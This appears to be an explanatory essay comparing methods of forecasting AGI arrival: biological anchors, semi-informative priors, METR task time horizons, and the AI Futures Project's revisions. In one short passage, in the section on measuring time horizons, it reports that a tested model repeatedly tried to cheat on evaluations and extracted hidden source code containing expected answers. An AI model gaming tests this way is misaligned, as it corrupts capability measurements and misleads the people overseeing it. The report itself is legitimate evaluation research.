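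The hardware arrived early, since the fastest supercomputer had passed ten trillion operations per second by 2002, but humanlike AI did not exist in 2010. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Moravec ignored training, according to a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but someone must first find the right program, and with neural networks that takes vastly more computation than running it.

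### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model would not have to be AGI, because machines could have that effect by working alongside people without matching them at everything.

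Cotra measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition. Her central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. She multiplies this by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. Her formula for the cost of training is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

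Here $F$ is the FLOP the model does in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples it needs. $H$, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For answering customers' phone calls, $H$ might be a few minutes, or much less because a bad sentence is often recognizable at once. For skills that evolution shaped over generations, $H$ could be years.

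If $F$ is $10^{16}$ and the model needs $10^{15}$ examples, a horizon of one second gives $10^{31}$ FLOP, and a horizon of four months (about $10^7$ seconds) gives $10^{38}$. Cotra thought any horizon from a second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

She made six estimates in all, which she calls anchors. Epoch AI lists their medians and weights:

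| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
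| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback in weeks or years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra started the lifetime figure from biology, then raised it, partly to fit recent AI results, before deriving a date. A brain doing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 32 years, or a billion seconds, does $10^{24}$ FLOP in total, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Her median is 10,000 times higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have meant that AI systems already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, and they weren't.

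### From a requirement to a year

Cotra's report assumes that the most expensive training run costs \$1 billion in 2025 and that a dollar then buys $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Spending doubles every two years, and the price of computing halves every two and a half. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. With three years for the algorithms, the computation a developer can afford $t$ years after 2025, adjusted for better algorithms, is

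$$10^9 \times 4\times10^{17} \times 2^{t/2} \times 2^{t/2.5} \times 2^{t/3} = 4\times10^{26} \times 2^{1.23t}$$

This reaches the medium-horizon requirement of $3 \times 10^{34}$ after 21 years, in 2046. The calculation leaves out gains in algorithms between 2020 and 2025, which would make the date slightly earlier. If the requirement is a thousand times larger, developers need ten more doublings, which take eight years at 1.23 doublings a year.

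Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For a \$24 trillion economy growing by 3% a year, the cap takes effect in about 2042, and progress is slower after that.

| Requirement | Date without the cap | Date with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP | 2038 | 2038 |
| $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 2046 | 2048 |
| $3 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP | 2054 | 2061 |

A millionfold disagreement about the requirement therefore shifts the date by 16 to 23 years. Exponential growth makes even very large errors in the biology tolerable, which is a strength of the method, but it also makes the date depend heavily on the growth rate.

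Cotra's weighted combination of all the anchors gave an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she was willing to use these probabilities as a rough forecast of transformative AI itself for dates 10 to 50 years ahead. She expected them to be too high for earlier dates, because data or regulation could delay AI, and too low for later dates, because researchers would probably have found another route.

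### Why Cotra moved to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Her most important reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then develop the rest. An AI that writes code for AI research also doesn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so shorter horizons became more plausible.

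She gave less weight to recent results. Neural networks had kept improving with size, as she had assumed, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She also corrected her hardware figures. Newer chips were two to three times better than the ones she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting more computation out of each chip. Together these differences made computing nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. In the calculation above, that brings the date forward by less than three years.

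By her own account, most of the ten-year change came from rethinking what a transformative model must be able to do, which is evidence against the view that forecasters only follow the news. But she also wrote that she had constantly heard her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, and she was unsure how to correct for that.

### Keeping the theory and changing the trends

If the biology determines the date, forecasters who accept the same requirement should get similar dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) tests this using predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which about 30 superforecasters predicted quantities close to some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put these predictions into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the requirement unchanged.

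| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | \$1 billion in 2025 | \$35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2, and longer later | 8.4 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The median moved 40 years, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly than Cotra did and, to a lesser extent, the price of computing to fall more slowly. The superforecasters would probably have considered even 2090 too early. They gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas the model gives about 35% with their inputs, although their definition was based on economic growth of 15% in a year.

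By July 2023, a developer had already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Spending since then also seems to be growing faster than Cotra's forecast of a doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include serving customers and running experiments as well as training, so the comparison is loose.

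Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's inputs were fairly accurate for spending and hardware prices but far too low for algorithmic progress. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Alexander estimates that she expected computing and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year, and that they actually improved 10.7-fold. The calculation above implies expected growth of only 2.4-fold, perhaps because Cotra expected spending to grow faster before 2025 than after it.

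Cotra based her forecast for algorithms mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecasting model. If efficiency triples every year and everything else in the calculation stays the same, the 2046 date becomes 2035. Making the computation requirement a thousand times smaller instead would bring the date forward only to 2038.

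Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one badly estimated input ruined the result. He supports this with John Crox's 2025 update of a later model that had started from Cotra's requirement. With new data, the model gave a date of 2030, which "matches the current vibes". Agreement with current opinion is a weak test because recent progress has shaped both. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, Cotra's original forecast may look better than the corrected one.

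New trend data also account for only part of the change in Crox's result, moving the forecast date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change came from cutting the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, based on a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. By then, the estimate was based on an observation of current AI instead of on the brain.

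### How much of the model is biology

Even in Cotra's original version, few of the inputs for the brain-sized networks, which carry 65% of the weight, came from biology:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computation done by a brain | Neuroscience |
| Tenfold allowance for inefficient designs | Judgement about the networks of 2020 |
| Number of parameters | Ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks |
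| Number of training examples | Measurements of how existing networks learn |
| Horizon length | Judgement |
| Price of computing | Past trend, adjusted by judgement |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Past trend in image classifiers, slowed by judgement |
| Spending | Judgement about what companies would pay, with a cap |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model of AI "takeoff" and Epoch AI's GATE model both used Cotra's method to estimate the computation needed for AGI, then added the effect of AI speeding up research. Their agreement with her estimate is therefore not independent support for it.

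### Forecasting from failure alone

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, had earlier tried to leave out nearly everything researchers know about AI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

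He treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is $1/N$, then after $n$ failures the chance in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

The number $v$ determines how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson favours values near 1. With $v = 1$, an initial estimate of one in ten falls to one in twenty after ten failures.

The mathematician Laplace's rule for events about which nothing is known amounts to setting $N$ at 2. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, the chance in the next year is then 1 in 66. The chance of 16 more failures is

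$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \cdots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 80\%$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore looked at how often other ambitious research succeeds and chose an $N$ of 300. The chance for the next year becomes 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 falls to about 4%.

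Here the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. People who infer from AI's long history of disappointment that AGI must be far off are mostly relying on their initial view of how hard it would be.

The rule also makes the median date recede faster than in the old joke. With these numbers, the median wait after 64 failures is 363 years, and each further year of failure adds one year to the wait. The median date therefore moves two years later for every year that passes, even though the forecaster's rule stays the same.

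Davidson got higher probabilities when he measured effort by growth in inputs instead of by calendar years. Using researcher-years as the input gives 8% by 2036, and using the computation for the largest AI systems gives 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many more trials than the same number of past years. But these estimates required forecasts of how the inputs would grow. For his estimates up to 2100, he assumed that spending on computation would reach \$1 billion by 2036, a level that Cotra, who worked at the same organization, had expected for a single training run by 2025.

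Davidson combined the versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He meant these figures as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence. In 2021 he thought they were too high for the next few years, because they ignored how far the best AI systems were from AGI. Anyone adjusting them today would have to account for how much closer AI has come since then.

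### What a brain can't settle

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison with brains altogether. In Alexander's paraphrase, he predicts that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 30 years away when she published it. Her side replies in the same essay that the method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used earlier. If so, the date was stable, as a date from a settled theory should be, but only because the trends behind it were stable. It moved a long way once people put different growth rates into the model.

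Yudkowsky also argues that a new kind of algorithm could make the calculation irrelevant, since an AI designed differently from the brain might need less computation than the brain does. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions a not entirely serious bet he made at even odds on 2030. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted the comparison because they thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so developers could reach the estimated amount of computation and still not have AGI.

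Alexander replies that no such upheaval has happened since 2020 and that progress has stayed smooth enough to measure. This is a fair defence of treating computation as the main input, but algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, so algorithms have contributed nearly as much as additional computing. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right that a forecast can't treat algorithms as a minor correction, though he seems to have been wrong so far about a sudden change of method.

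The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist picked the wrong trend but was right that one or two doubtful inputs could determine the answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, made the related point that the model's range of dates was too narrow because Cotra used single values for some of the growth rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

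Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for bounding the date, as he argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. It would be surprising if developers who could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution still couldn't produce intelligence. This gives a loose upper limit on the computation needed, though Cotra didn't treat it as firm, since she gave a 10% chance that more would be needed. There is no comparable lower limit, because nobody knows how efficient a learning algorithm can be.

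A theory that fixed the date would have to say what an AI can do given a certain amount of computation and data. Researchers can predict how a network's errors in predicting text will fall as it grows, but they have no accepted way to tell how few errors it must make before it can do a scientist's job. Cotra used the brain to fill that gap. Other theorists fill it differently, and a comparison by Epoch AI shows how little their models agree:

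| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 78% |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 25% | 88% |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% |
| Counting the insights still needed | 8% | 15% |

The four models' results differ partly because the models predict different things, but a reader who trusted them all equally would learn little about whether to expect AGI this century.

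The missing theory matters less the faster AI improves. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of $10^{13}$. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth in the calculation above, developers would take about 35 years to get from one to the other. At 10.7-fold growth, they would take less than 13, but growth that fast can't continue for long, because spending would soon exceed any plausible share of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that a national project costing 0.8% of American GDP each year for three years could pay for a training run of about $10^{29}$ FLOP. This is ten times the lifetime anchor but only a thousandth of the short-horizon one, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference. They would do so in seven years if their efficiency tripled every year, but comparisons with the brain can't be used to predict whether algorithms will keep improving at that rate.

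## Forecasts that extend measured trends

Trend extrapolation avoids the question of how much a brain computes. A forecaster chooses a measure of what AI can do, works out how fast it has been growing, decides what level would count as the milestone, and extends the trend until it gets there. If the measure doubles at regular intervals, the date is

$$D = t_0 + d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

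Here $H_0$ is the level at time $t_0$, $d$ is the doubling time and $H^*$ is the threshold for the milestone.

If growth continues at the same rate, the forecast date $D$ does not change, because each doubling time that passes leaves one doubling fewer to go. A forecaster who followed this rule strictly would keep the same date when a new model landed on the trend line, however impressive it seemed. The date should change only when results depart from the trend, or when the forecaster revises the growth rate or the threshold.

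### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Many recent forecasts of this kind use METR's task time horizon. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

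METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at such a number. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

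where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the AI's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. The curve reaches 80% at $t = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, an AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of only two.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

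METR's testers also start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse on messier work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The growth rate depends partly on which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

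The time horizons of newer models are hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to be difficult for the model. METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that task set unreliable.

Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned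 that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### From three hours to a year of work

METR's May 2026 result for the Mythos preview was a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. If the milestone requires an AI that can do a working year's project, about 2,000 hours, at the same success rate, it is $\log_2(2000/3.1) = 9.3$ doublings away. That would take about 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 51 months if it doubles every five and a half. A three-year project would require another 1.6 doublings.

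| Doubling time | One month of work | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | January 2030 |
| 5.5 months | January 2029 | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 | September 2032 |

The dates in the table are all based on the same measurement, and they span five years. That is a wide range for someone planning for 2028, but much narrower than in surveys of AI researchers. People who accept the method can disagree a lot about the inputs and still predict milestone dates within a few years of each other.

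Errors in the starting value have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the one-year date in that row by less than four months.

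A more serious worry is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the two-to-30-minute range could exaggerate how fast horizons will grow beyond it.

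However, the growth since o3 lies entirely above that stretch, and it has not been slow. METR's estimated time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, published ten months later. That is 2.7 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true doubling time could be anywhere from two to six and a half months, and METR changed its task set between the two estimates.

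### The AI Futures Project's model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project starts from a trend like this one and adds a feedback loop. Its model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. In the original version, the forecaster judges what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts that into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates how quickly AI companies will reach that amount. As AI takes over more of the coding, software improves faster, so the Automated Coder arrives earlier than it would at a constant growth rate. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain input and then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

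| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New measures, little overall change for Lifland |
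| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, so their dates can't be compared directly. An Automated Coder is easier to build than AGI, so the move from 2028 for AGI to late 2029 for an Automated Coder was a longer delay than the difference between the dates. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the November revision was also larger than the difference between its dates.

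Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". The other authors expected slower progress, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

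In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one after Opus 4.6 impressed him. The table of doubling times allows a rough comparison of his two changes. With a three-year threshold, the shorter doubling time moves the date from May 2031 to January 2030, 16 months earlier. Lowering the threshold to one year moves it another seven months earlier. On this estimate, the new data on doubling times account for about 70% of the revision and the lower threshold for the rest.

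Nobody knew in advance how useful an AI with a 12-hour horizon would be to a software company, so lowering the threshold is reasonable if such a model does more of the work than people expected. But Kokotajlo had not said beforehand what an AI with that horizon should be able to do, so it is hard to tell whether he changed the threshold because he learned something or because the model impressed him. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated research was coming soon.

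By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

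$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

Uplift is much easier to connect to the milestone than a time horizon is, because a company with an Automated Coder would by definition need no human programmers. But it is harder to measure. Here is the same calculation with four starting values that were available at the time:

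| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experimental result | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's experimental result | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR's figures are probably too low. In February, METR (2026) explained that its experiment was missing data from the keenest users of AI and on the tasks where AI would help most, because developers had become less willing to work without it. METR had also cut their pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably added to the gaps.

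All three measures gave Kokotajlo similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the group found encouraging. They concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. The forecasters also ended up with quite different final distributions, although they shared a model and had read the same evidence:

| August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
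|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts nearly agree on how soon AGI could arrive, but they differ on how likely it is that something will disrupt the trend, which can't be determined from the trend itself.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

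Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation, from August to October 2026, into whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

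The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

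Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation.

Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the pace of research normally rises by less than researchers' productivity.

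In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But how surprising this is depends on which of METR's numbers is right. If the overall acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for the same share of it, the speed-up from AI is $1.4^{0.8}$, or about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

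The group's forecast changed within a week of METR's report. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. By November all the authors thought one likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can do all white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They named METR's report as the largest single influence, and checked it against several simple extrapolations:

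| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of improvement in judgement about research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in speed from each extra point of test score | July or December 2027 |
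| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone, if one occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The calculation based on ECI points gives December if we assume that staff reports are accurate, and July if we assume that AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago. An earlier start to the speed-up implies slower growth since then, so it gives the later date.

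The first three methods assume that progress will not accelerate further as AI takes over more research, so their dates could be too late. But the six methods are not independent, because most rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and some use its employees' impressions of their own productivity. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for reasons that won't recur, most of the dates would be too early.

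The group got the filtered model's date of February 2027 by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and taking their median. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one history in 25 met that condition. Predicting the speed-up so poorly is a reason to doubt the model, yet the new date relies on the same model for what happens next. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later. The group looked for the mistake that had made the model too slow, but reached no firm conclusion.

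### What counts as a long enough task

A trend forecast still depends on a judgment about what the job requires, because the forecaster has to choose a threshold. METR can measure how fast horizons grow, but no measurement shows that an AI with a one-year horizon can run a company's programming. A critic can therefore accept all of METR's data and still forecast a date ten years later.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this criticism using figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the time horizons that forecasters infer from test scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, starting from OpenAI's figure would make the forecast date about 20 months later.

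Forecasters can reply that they have already allowed for METR's tasks being tidier than real work, since that is one reason to require a horizon of a year instead of a week. A year of messy work is a much harder test than a year of tidy work, so someone who lowers the starting value to reflect messy work should also lower the threshold to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

That reply doesn't address Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. If the gap keeps widening, a fixed allowance for messiness won't be enough. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but the forecasters who revised their dates in November also relied on only about a year of data.

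### Whether the growth rate will hold

A small change in the pace of growth makes a large difference over nine doublings. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year horizon then arrives after 25 months instead of 37, in June 2028. The choice of threshold also hardly matters any more, since the waiting times add up to

$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40 \text{ months}$$

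and the horizon passes every finite length by September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the one-year horizon takes 57 months and arrives in early 2031.

METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. More recent results suggest some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributes this to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the growth rate for a while without starting a feedback loop, so we can't tell from this result alone whether doubling times will keep getting shorter.

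Progress might also stall at the parts of research that are hardest to test. Companies improve their models at coding and mathematics by training them on problems with checkable answers. This method works less well for teaching models to choose a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

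This matters more for a SAR than for an Automated Coder, because a SAR must match the best researcher's taste. Halstead had noted in August that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary tests of research taste by P-Zero Research. Those tests had verifiable answers, so both results could be right. If so, extending the trend for judgement that a computer can mark would give too early a date for judgement that a computer can't mark.

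### Relying on the companies' own evidence

Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Kokotajlo defends the uplift trend by arguing that a constant bias would not change it much. If employees always overstate the gain by the same proportion, the gain still doubles at the same rate. But enthusiasm for AI may well have grown along with its abilities, in which case the surveys would exaggerate the growth rate too. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly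 because the Mythos preview had been ahead of the long-term trend and partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

People who use AI at work don't seem to extrapolate their own gains in this way. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If the gain above 1 grew by the same factor again, the multiplier would reach 4.3 by March 2027, but they forecast 2.5. They may know about obstacles not reflected in the trend, or they may find it hard to imagine exponential growth.

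Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind the largest revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so Anthropic probably did not dictate the conclusion.

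Because of the redactions, outsiders still cannot check whether the acceleration will continue, which is the step that matters most for a 2027 date. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might disagree on a date even if they saw all of it.

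## Forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2050. But many of the people who give such dates have also forecast test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries a few years ahead, and enough of those forecasts have reached their target dates to compare them with the results.

### Test scores

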